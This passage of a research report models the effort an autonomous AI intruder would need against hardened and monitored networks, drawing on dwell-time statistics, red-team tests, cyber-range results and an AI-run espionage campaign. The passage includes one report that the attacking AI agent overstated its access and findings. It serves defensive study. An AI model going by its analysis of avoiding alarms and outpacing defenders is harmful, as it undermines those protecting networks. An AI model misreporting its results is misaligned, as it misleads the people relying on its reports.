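Neither reply helps much with a plan that depends on a particular strong target. Mass crime is the wrong evidence for that case, and attacks on chosen organisations, such as the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025, are much more useful. Even in those attacks, a failure against a strong target may mean only that the attacker tried what it knew and gave up, in which case the defence worked without producing many hard steps.

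### Failed attempts that raise the alarm

Repeated attempts are cheap in tokens, but each failure may tell the defender that someone is trying to get in. Herley notes that scalable attacks are very visible, and that they alert defenders as well as rival criminals. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure raises the alarm with probability a. An attempt then ends in success with probability p, in an alarm with probability (1 − p)a, and otherwise in nothing, after which the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the first alarm is

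p/[p + (1 − p)a].

An attacker whose method works once in 100 attempts wins this race about 91% of the time if one failure in 1,000 raises the alarm, about 50% if one in 100 does, and 9% if one in ten does. Saving tokens by repetition is therefore a good strategy only against inattentive defenders.

An attacker can make many of its mistakes where the target's defenders won't see them. According to the Army's training manual, simulations are valuable because they allow unlimited repetitions before a unit trains in the field, and an intruder can likewise practise on its own copy of a program the target uses. It can also spread its attempts over many organisations, so that an alarm at one does not immediately help the others, although this advantage lasts less long if defenders share what they have seen. Neither approach works fully against a single network with unusual protections and people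 or AI systems watching it closely, because the attacker cannot copy protections it has not yet seen and all its attempts risk alerting the same defender.

This creates a conflict within the routine view, because an intruder that relies on going unnoticed should make few attempts, while one that relies on many copies will make a great many. Against thousands of weak targets, an intruder can do both, because each defender sees only a few of the attempts. Against one strong target it has to choose, and if it stays quiet, it gives up making many attempts, which was its easiest substitute for reasoning.

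## The view that difficulty comes in bursts

On an intermediate view, an intruder that can't get past an obstacle by repetition has to reason, but it may not have to reason again when it next meets the same obstacle. When defenders change something, one of the intruder's methods stops working everywhere. The intruder works out a replacement once and can then use it routinely until the defenders' next change. Hard steps therefore come in bursts, and the amount of extra reasoning depends on how many changes defenders make during a campaign and hardly at all on the number of steps.

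Microsoft caused something like this when it restricted macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals used to spread malicious software. It announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that it would block two kinds of macro by default. The security company Proofpoint estimates in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of the two kinds fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using one kind fell from just under 70 to just over 21. Attackers turned to other types of file, and a researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* was struck by the speed and scope of their experiments.

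One company's decision spoiled a method for criminals everywhere, and a period of experimenting followed. But the decline took months and was incomplete. Campaign counts also don't measure how much reasoning attackers did, and an attacker who copied a replacement method from someone else had little to work out.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Whether a change causes a burst depends on what it takes away from the intruder. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post by the security practitioner David Bianco, ranks the clues that defenders can use to detect an intruder by how much trouble blocking each one causes the intruder. The security company Mandiant had just published a report on a Chinese espionage group, and defenders were circulating its long list of internet domain names. Bianco thought they were neglecting more valuable data on how the group's 40 or so tools behaved.

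Hash values are at the bottom of Bianco's Pyramid of Pain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so an intruder loses almost nothing when defenders block one. The next level is IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Bianco writes that a reasonably advanced intruder can usually replace one "without even breaking stride". Domain names are slightly harder to replace because the intruder has to register, pay for and host them, and a new name can take a day or two to become visible across the internet. Replacing any of the three is still a routine step.

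The middle level consists of network and host artifacts, the traces in traffic or on a machine that distinguish an intruder from ordinary users. An intruder who loses access because of such a trace has to find out what gave it away and then reconfigure its tool. The repair may be trivial once the cause is clear, so this level requires some new reasoning, but perhaps not much. The next level up is the tools themselves. If defenders learn to recognise a tool in enough different ways, the intruder has to abandon it, find or write another, and learn to use it.

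Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top. These are the ways an intruder works, whichever tools it uses. Defenders who respond to them quickly enough force the intruder to learn new behaviour, which Bianco considers the most time-consuming thing they can make it do. If they do this across many behaviours, he thinks the intruder must either give up or reinvent itself from scratch.

The ranking matters for the burst view because only some of a defender's changes produce hard steps. A defender who blocks 500 addresses and one behaviour in a fortnight has made 501 changes, but probably only the blocked behaviour requires much thought from the attacker.

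### Judgement or measurement

Bianco bases his ranking on judgement and examples and gives no measurements, but he is experienced. *David Bianco*, a profile by the training organisation SANS, credits him with more than 20 years in the field, mainly in detecting and responding to incidents. Later writers have attached times to the levels, also without measuring them. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates under an hour to get round a blocked hash, a day or two to replace an IP address and possibly months to redesign an operation's behaviour. Bianco had given a day or two for changing domain names and thought that intruders could change IP addresses at will.

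Researchers have tried to make the ranking more exact. According to the abstract of a 2024 ShmooCon talk, *Summiting the Pyramid (of Pain)*, the pyramid gives no sufficient way to quantify how well a detection withstands an adversary's changes. The project behind the talk, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid*, scores each detection on a grid by type of clue and source of data. A detection scores higher if the clue is hard for the adversary to change and the data is hard to manipulate. The scores make comparisons more consistent, but they don't measure the hours or tokens an intruder needs to recover.

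The idea behind the pyramid's top level, that intruders find it hard to change their habits, has some statistical support. Mouchoux and Moerman (2024), in *To Change Or To Stick*, note that practitioners use the pyramid widely although it lacks an academic foundation. They searched 17,153 public articles from 2007 to 2020 for techniques that a group tends to use together, and found 901 rules of the form "if technique X, then probably technique Y" across 16 groups. However, analysts often attribute an attack to a group because of the techniques used, which would make groups look consistent even if they weren't. Several articles may also describe the same attack. And a group may keep its habits because nobody has forced it to change them, so the rules don't show how hard a change would be.

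The ranking may also fit AI agents less well than people. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) argues that AI lets attackers replace the clues at the bottom so quickly that blocking them is too slow, and advises defenders to concentrate on behaviour. This doesn't change the order of the levels. But blocking behaviour hinders attackers partly because people need time to learn a new way of working, and an AI agent may already have learned several in training. If defenders block one, the agent might only need to switch to another.

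### Counting the hard problems

Suppose a campaign lasts T days and defenders make an effective change every c days, where c is the countermeasure cycle. They then make T/c changes. If each change defeats m methods that the agent still needs, and the agent solves each problem once, the number of hard problems is

(T/c) × m.

Dividing this by the number of steps, N, gives the share of hard steps, q, for the cost formula used earlier.

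The invented plan had 10,000 steps, with 5,000 tokens for a routine step and 5 million for a hard one. Without opposition, every step is routine and the plan takes 50 million tokens. Suppose it runs for 90 days, and defenders make a change every 15 days that defeats four methods. The six changes create 24 hard problems, which take another 120 million tokens and bring the total to about 170 million, or 3.4 times as much. If defenders make such a change every hour, 2,160 changes create 8,640 hard problems, and the plan takes about 865 times as many tokens as it would unopposed.

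| Time between changes | Hard problems in 90 days | Share of steps made hard | Cost multiple at a ratio of 37 | Cost multiple at a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 0.04% | 1.01 | 1.4 |
| 15 days | 24 | 0.24% | 1.09 | 3.4 |
| 1 day | 360 | 3.6% | 2.3 | 37 |
| 1 hour | 8,640 | 86.4% | 32 | 864 |

The share of hard steps equals the number of methods each change defeats divided by the number of steps the agent completes between changes. If defenders make a change every 15 days, the agent completes about 1,667 steps per cycle, and four of them are hard. If they make one every hour, it completes fewer than five, so it has almost no time to reuse a method, and the burst view becomes the view that nearly every step is hard. If changes come more often than about every 52 minutes, the agent completes fewer than four steps per cycle, and every step is hard. If the cycle is longer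 than the campaign, defenders respond after the agent has finished, and every step stays routine. People who hold the first two views might therefore agree about how opposition works and differ only about how fast defenders respond.

The hourly case is worse for the agent than the multiple of 864 suggests. At nearly 14 hours of reasoning each, the 8,640 problems would keep about 56 copies busy around the clock for 90 days. By the time a copy solved one problem, defenders would have made more than a dozen further changes, any of which might have spoiled the solution. Some defenders aim for this. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) describes the hope that a system will change faster than an attacker can study it and prepare an attack.

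An agent that works faster faces fewer hard problems. If it finished the same plan in 30 days, with defenders making a change every 15 days, it would face eight hard problems and use about 1.8 times as many tokens as it would unopposed. Running more copies spreads the extra work over more networks. Suppose 100 copies each carry out the plan in a different network, and defenders make the same changes in all of them. If the copies share solutions, they still face only 24 hard problems in total, which add about 2.4% to the 5 billion tokens they would use unopposed. But working faster or in more places also gives defenders more to notice, which could shorten the time between changes.

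### Whether solutions carry over

The calculation assumes that a solution found in one place by one copy works for other copies elsewhere. If the 100 copies can't share solutions, each solves the same 24 problems, and together they use about 17 billion tokens instead of about 5.1 billion. Copies of one model running in the same software should be able to share solutions easily, provided they can communicate without being detected. It is less certain that a solution would work in a different place or for a different model.

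The best evidence comes from agents that save what they learn as "skills", files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when needed. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) tested the same library of skills, derived with OpenAI's GPT-4o, on six models. The average number of turns fell for every model, by 7.7% to 68.2%. But *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that success depended on which agent had written the skills. One set raised another agent's accuracy from 37.2% to 51.9%, while a set written by a different agent left it at about 37%. *Skill Transfer* (2026) cites research in which a skill that helped one agent harmed another.

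Skills may also help mainly with the exact problem the agent has already solved. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested a system that saves a solution after a checking program has confirmed it. On AppWorld, a test using simulated everyday apps, skills raised success by 5.9 to 22.2 points on tasks whose own solutions had been used to build a skill. On other tasks from the same scenarios, the change was between −1.4 and +2.1 points for all but one model. The system was more successful at carrying skills from one game to another, but the AppWorld results suggest that an agent that has found a way past one company's new protection may do much better against the same protection elsewhere than against a similar one.

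Part of the effort of solving a problem is checking the solution. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that skills curated by human experts raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents wrote their own skills before attempting a task, their pass rates fell by 8 to 11.5 points, partly because those skills contained confident errors. An agent in a benchmark can retry until it has a solution worth saving, but on a real target the risk of setting off alarms limits repeated attempts.

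Real attackers also test methods before using them. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company found about a dozen AI agents writing malicious software and testing it against three commercial security products. The agents saved every result and built on it in the next round, and the operator later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware. This is one vendor's account, and it doesn't show how much reasoning each later use took. But it fits the burst view well, since the agents did the inventive work before the operator used it.

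The calculation also assumes that reusing a solution takes no more tokens than any other routine step. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) had a small model adapt saved plans to new tasks, which cut the average cost by only about half and kept about 97% of the accuracy. Their tasks had no opponent, and the average includes tasks for which no saved plan existed, so the figure doesn't apply directly here. Still, reuse can take more tokens than invention. Suppose 1,000 of the plan's steps use replacement methods, and each takes a tenth as many tokens as a hard step because the agent has to adapt the method to the situation. These steps take 500 million tokens, more than four times what the 24 inventions took, and raise the cost multiple from 3.4 to about 13.

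### Defenders who vary their answers

The other assumption is that defenders respond the same way everywhere. Suppose instead that the plan runs through ten networks and the defenders of each respond differently. The 24 hard problems become 240, and the multiple rises from 3.4 to about 25. With about 417 different responses to each change, every step would be hard, even if defenders still made a change only every 15 days. Defenders can therefore make the first view true by varying their responses as well as by making changes quickly.

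Software designers have tried to exploit this by making each copy of a program slightly different. *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries* describes the ideal, in which an attacker needs a separate solution for every user, but reports that attackers have found general ways round existing schemes. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) summarises mixed findings by Evans and colleagues. Randomising a program's internal layout gave no advantage against attacks designed to bypass it. It at most doubled the time needed for another kind of attack, but could help a great deal against two others if the system changed quickly enough. The difficulty for attackers therefore depends on how many separate solutions the variants require, which may be only one.

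*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) simulated an attacker that had to spend resources to develop each new method, over 100 matches. When the defender switched between platforms at random, the attacker began to gain at around match 40, about when it had enough resources for two methods, because some methods worked on more than one platform. When the defender chose platforms for their diversity, the attacker gained nothing until just before match 60, but then quickly caught up. Diversity prolonged the difficult phase but did not make it permanent, though the timing depended on how many resources the simulation required for a new method.

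Variety also makes more work for defenders, who must test and maintain every version. In the simulations of *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (2021), regularly replacing programs with different ones sometimes removed a compromised program and sometimes replaced a secure program with a vulnerable one. AI defenders might make separate defenses easier to write and check. At present, large suppliers have good reason to give every customer the same defense. According to Virtualization Review, a Microsoft system that automatically identifies malicious indicators sends them to every customer of one of its security products. This protects all of those customers quickly, but it leaves an intruder with only one defense to get around.

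## How often intruders are interrupted, and what it costs them

The burst view depends on how often defenders change something. Records of real intrusions show how long intruders go unnoticed, but don't directly show how often defenders make changes. Until someone notices an intruder, active defenders have nothing to respond to.

### The timing condition

The security writer Winn Schwartau described defence as a race. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for practitioners, and the basic one is

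P > D + R.

P is the time a protection delays the intruder, D is the time the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender takes to react. A network is secure if P is greater than D + R. Schwartau illustrates this with a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers count on two minutes before the police arrive, which gives them 121 seconds to steal what they can.

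Schwartau thinks nobody can measure P for a computer network, so he advises defenders to assume that it is zero and to treat D + R as their exposure, the time an intruder has to do damage. Reaction usually takes up most of that time. In his example, software detects an attack in 10 seconds, but alerting somebody takes two minutes, and that person needs five minutes to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem, so the exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

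An intruder who can finish within D + R faces hardening but no active defence. For a longer plan, the number of steps the intruder completes before the first response is D + R divided by the time per step. A routine step in the invented plan took 50 seconds of reasoning, so one copy of the agent would complete 11 steps in Schwartau's 9 minutes and 10 seconds. This count leaves out the time its tools need to run, and several copies working in the same network could complete more steps.

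### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the company's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days for 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. The median was two days for customers whose networks Sophos monitored and five for organisations that called in its incident responders.

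Sophos and Mandiant see different victims. Most of the organisations in the Sophos data have fewer than 1,000 employees, while Mandiant works on targeted attacks and saw more espionage in 2025 than in 2024. An agent pursuing a long plan inside a particular organisation probably resembles the spies Mandiant investigates more than the thieves behind much of the Sophos data.

Detection can be much quicker when defenders are expecting an attack. Cyberbit (2026), a company that sells training for security teams, reports on more than 1,600 team exercises and training cycles with simulated attacks. The median time to detection was 62 minutes, and teams took another 71 minutes to first respond. The table converts these times into the number of steps a single copy of the agent could take working without a break.

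| Situation | Time | Routine steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage cases (Mandiant) | 122 days | about 211,000 |
| All cases (Mandiant) | 14 days | about 24,000 |
| Unmonitored networks (Sophos) | 5 days | about 8,600 |
| Monitored networks (Sophos) | 2 days | about 3,500 |
| Exercises, up to first response (Cyberbit) | 133 minutes | about 160 |

One copy of the agent would take a little under six days to complete the hypothetical 10,000-step plan. In the median Mandiant case, it would have time to finish the plan twice before anyone noticed, and in a monitored Sophos network it would get about a third of the way through. In the exercises, it would complete less than 2% of the plan before the defenders did anything.

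Dwell time also overstates how often defenders interrupt intruders, because it ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, however that happens. The victim's own organisation noticed first in 52% of Mandiant's cases, an outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up data and demand payment, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time, after finishing most of what they came to do.

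These files are also biased in the opposite direction, because companies whose staff remove an intruder within ten minutes rarely need to hire outside investigators. The quickest interruptions are therefore likely to be missing, and there are probably many more very short intrusions than either company's figures show.

Intruders often spread before anyone could reasonably stop them. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures "breakout time", the time from a criminal's first access to the move to a second machine. It averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Sophos found that attackers typically tried to reach the servers that manage a network's accounts and permissions within 3.4 hours. Some criminal groups break in and then hand their access to another group. Mandiant found that the median handoff took 22 seconds, down from more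 than eight hours in 2022, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in.

Defenders sometimes detect attackers just too late to stop a theft. In the Sophos cases, attackers stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before somebody detected them. Slightly faster defenders might have prevented many of these thefts, or the attackers may have been detected because they copied a lot of data.

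Attackers have met so little resistance that they have had little reason to invent anything. Sophos reports that they used the same methods as in earlier years, and that only five of the 30 most common tools differed from the previous year's list. The routine view predicts this, but the findings show only what attackers do when the old methods still work. They also cover mostly human attackers in 2025. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes in *M-Trends 2026* that he does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

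### Two organisations under the same attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams, staff who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. In August 2026 it published the results of two simultaneous tests, one at a government services body and one at a water utility, in which the red team used comparable methods. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the team's findings at length.

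The government body never noticed the attack. Its security staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, many rated more serious than the alarms the red team set off. They looked at some of the real alarms but couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did, so they closed the case as a false alarm. The red team reached every sensitive system on its list, then checked the security staff's email for signs of suspicion and found none.

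IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at the water utility caught the red team's first attempts and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At 50 seconds a step, an agent would have had time for between two and 24 steps. The red team could continue only because the test then assumed that the break-in had succeeded. It eventually took over the utility's whole network and its cloud accounts. Staff stopped it once more by isolating a machine on the way to the utility's industrial equipment, but they noticed unusual activity in the cloud only after the team had got in.

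The same attackers were never interrupted at one organisation but were interrupted at least four times at the other. Four interruptions are few for an operation that took over an entire network, but the first three were enough to keep the red team out. A real intruder would then have had to find another way in. The test skipped that step, so it does not measure the effort that distinguishes the three views.

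CISA's earlier tests look more like the one at the government body. CISA (2023) describes an organisation with mature defences that never detected the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. SecurityWeek reports that in another test, a federal agency had not found the intruders in the five months before CISA told it about them. In the first test, hardening was more effective than the defenders. Extra login checks kept the red team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time before it could carry out a workable plan for a second.

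### Why defenders hold back

The water utility had an advantage because its staff knew what normal activity looked like. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that the difference between the two organisations "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". The same article cites a survey in which security analysts spent 68% of their day sorting alerts and gathering data by hand. Software that acts on every alert would save that time but would also act on false alarms.

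Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured this trade-off at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They built a cyber range of 37 virtual machines, in which simulated employees sent emails and opened files, and ran an automated attack program in it for two hours at a time. Over 134 of these episodes, they compared three automatic defenders that could shut a machine down or disconnect it from the network with a fourth that did nothing. One of the three followed a simple rule and acted whenever it saw an alert, and the other two had learned their behaviour in simulation. Five people with experience of reading security logs also tried the task with the same two actions.

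The score counted both the damage from machines the attacker controlled and the disruption from machines the defender disabled. The attacker headed more or less straight for its target in some episodes and roamed in others. The table gives the averages with simulated employees at work. It shows the better of the two learned agents, the one trained with false alarms.

| Defender | Roaming attacker: damage | Disruption | Total | Direct attacker: damage | Disruption | Total |
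|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Automatic rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned agent | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The rule reduced the roaming attacker's damage by 81%, but it disabled so many machines that its total cost was higher than doing nothing. The same was true against the direct attacker, and in both settings without simulated employees. The people did best because they ignored most of the false alarms. But their total cost against the direct attacker was about the same as doing nothing, and only two of them faced the roaming attacker, so the human results are suggestive at most.

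These totals depend on how heavily the network's owner weighs damage against disruption. Against the roaming attacker, the rule would beat doing nothing if damage counted about 15% more heavily than it did in the experiment. Against the direct attacker, damage would have to count nearly six times as heavily. A company that loses a day's work whenever it overreacts has good reason to wait for more evidence. But a government that believed a hostile AI system was inside its networks would accept far more disruption, and would interrupt the intruder much more often than the defenders in Mandiant's files did. Past records are therefore a poor guide to how often defenders would intervene if they thought the stakes were extreme.

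### AI agents as intruders

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an account of an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that an AI agent carried out 80 to 90% of the operation and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The group tried to enter about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic is the only source for these figures.

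*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a commentary by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes the campaign as needing little invention. The attackers used familiar, freely available tools and put their effort into the software that connected those tools to Claude. They divided the campaign into thousands of small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work. In this report's terms, these were mostly routine steps.

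The extra effort that Irregular does mention came from the attackers' own side. Claude regularly claimed access it did not have or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its claims, which slowed the campaign. Clausewitz would have called this friction, but the targets' defenders did not cause it. The figures also don't show why most of the 30 organisations escaped. Their defenders may have intervened, or the agent's known methods may have failed against good hardening.

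Anthropic ended the campaign by finding the accounts behind it and banning them over about ten days. This was an unusual kind of active defence, since one company could cut off the agent's reasoning in every target network at once. It would not work against an agent running on hardware its operator controls.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a two-week test of what defenders can see when an AI agent is at work. The test took place in a copy of AISI's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step chain that let it do so. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

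The discovery took less than £150 worth of tokens, one of the few published prices for something close to a hard step. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, that is at most roughly 40 million tokens, or eight of the hypothetical hard steps, including the routine searching that led up to the discovery. The model overcame only hardening, because nobody was trying to stop the agents.

One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced monitoring system flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as unusual, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and unexpected network traffic. Repeating attempts is an agent's easiest substitute for reasoning, so an agent that stopped doing it to avoid detection might have to reason more, even if no defender ever acted on an alert.

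### How resistance changes attackers' effort

Incident records include when defenders noticed an intruder, but very little about how hard the intruder had to think. Experiments with human attackers are a little more informative.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, drew on experiments in which students attacked a computer system with permission. They proposed that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker does not yet know enough to succeed often. In the standard phase, the attacker applies known methods, and breaches come much more quickly. In the innovative phase, the attacker has run out of known methods and has to invent new ones, so successes become rare again.

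The data best supported the middle part of this account, the standard phase. The times between breaches in that phase followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour did not depend on how long ago the last one was. If breaches come every ten hours on average, an attacker who has gone nine hours without one should still expect to wait another ten. The attackers did not slow down as they used up their methods, which they would have done if each breach had been harder than the last. Effort grew in proportion to the number of breaches for as long as the standard methods lasted.

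An AI model that has learned about security in training may skip most of the learning phase and start in the standard phase. Jonsson and Olovsson's model does not include a defender who takes methods away during the attack. Low success in the innovative phase is also an expectation in their model rather than a measured result, so the model can't provide a value for the cost ratio.

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2019) tested a defence that doesn't depend on detecting the intruder. More than 130 professional red-team members attacked test networks over two days. Some of the networks contained decoys, fake systems that existed only to mislead an intruder. The researchers told some participants that the network might use deception and said nothing about it to the others. This made four groups, one of which had neither decoys nor a warning.

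*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), a later analysis by the same team, compared how far the four groups progressed. Decoys and warnings together had the greatest effect on the attackers' behaviour. The warning gave attackers reason to doubt the real machines as well as the fake ones, even though it also told them what to look out for.

The study measured progress and behaviour, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from extra thought and how much from time wasted on fake machines. An AI agent could use quite different numbers of tokens on the two. Attacking a decoy with a known method takes a few more routine steps. Checking whether each machine is real adds reasoning to otherwise routine steps, which raises r, the number of tokens a routine step takes, but leaves q, the share of hard steps, unchanged. If such checks made every routine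 step take 50% more tokens, the invented plan would take 75 million tokens instead of 50 million, even with no hard steps.

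## What happens when AI attackers face hardened and defended networks

In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, researchers can choose the defenses an attacking AI agent faces and record everything it does. Incident records don't capture all of this activity. AISI began with weakly protected ranges that never react to an attack, and in December 2026 it published results from a hardened one. In April of that year, a group led by the company Alias Robotics had already put an AI defender into a simulated network.

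### A weakly protected network

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 stages, from exploring the network to taking it over, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all. Each stage takes an agent many actions, so a single stage may contain dozens of routine steps and perhaps a hard one.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 stages, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

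*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their progress grew with the logarithm of the tokens they used, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of stages. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 stages with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. It used about 1 million tokens per stage over the first 10 million and 14.5 million per stage over the other 90 million. If all stages were equally routine, the two rates would have been about the same.

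Later stages are longer, which explains some of the increase in token use. The best run in the comparison completed 22 stages, which the researchers estimated at 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need (AISI later raised the total to 20). By the original estimate, an expert would spend an average of about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 stages and 48 minutes on each of the last ten. But that is only a threefold difference, and token use per stage rose fourteenfold before Opus 4.6 reached the last ten.

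The rest of the increase probably comes from agents getting stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to stage 11 and then stalled. An agent that runs out of methods would behave this way, moving quickly through routine steps until it meets one it can't solve. But AISI points out that a stall may also mean the model can't sustain a long plan, and the progress curves don't distinguish the two explanations.

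If the logarithmic trend held, each further stage would need a token budget 45% larger than the one before, and Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to finish, 380 times its limit of 100 million. That projection is too far beyond the data to be reliable, but Mythos Preview sometimes finished within 100 million tokens. The number of tokens a hard step takes therefore depends on the agent as much as on the obstacle, and it can fall sharply from one model to the next.

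AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could repeat a known method until it ran out of tokens.

### A hardened network that nobody is watching

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI had not planted any route to that goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2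 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which adds that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. Twelve runs is a small sample, since a model that fails one run in five would still solve 12 in a row about 7% of the time.

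The agents had to invent part of the attack, so their runs must have included hard steps. AISI says they devised new techniques. Its technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, describes them forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes the range The Last Ones but failed every time on another, Zero Energy. The ranges differ in many ways, but one plausible reading is that Sol had a method for almost every stage of The Last Ones and could not invent the methods it needed for Zero Energy. The same hardening ended Sol's attempts, while the Astra models met some hard steps and solved them.

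If one copy of the AI could pass its notes to the next, an attack on an identical network would probably cost much less than $168. The skill experiments described earlier suggest that the saving would be much smaller on a network that is only similar.

### The limits of the Zero Energy result

Zero Energy had no security team or AI system responding to incidents, so hardening was the only defence the agents faced. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict how the models can be used in attacks. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the security updates released since September 2026.

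Other differences from a real company probably made the range harder. The agents had no internet access during the runs. The network was small, with no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that often give intruders a way in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed.

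An error in the network's configuration also gave the agents an advantage that AISI did not intend. They could reach internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. The results therefore leave out at least one part of the attack, which may have included hard steps. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will correct the error and test agents starting both outside and inside the network.

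Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. According to Diario TI, he expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

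How much time AI attackers have depends on the defenders. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run would have finished well within the two days that intruders typically went unnoticed in the networks Sophos monitored. The teams in Cyberbit's exercises, who were expecting an attack, first responded after 133 minutes, when the median run would have been about 14% complete. An intruder trying to avoid notice would also have to work differently from these agents, and probably more slowly.

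Some evidence suggests that evasion is improving less than other attacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on a set of evasion tasks and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 51% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's result is more favourable to the attacker, perhaps because its network was less hardened than Irregular's hardest targets.

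### A network with an AI defender

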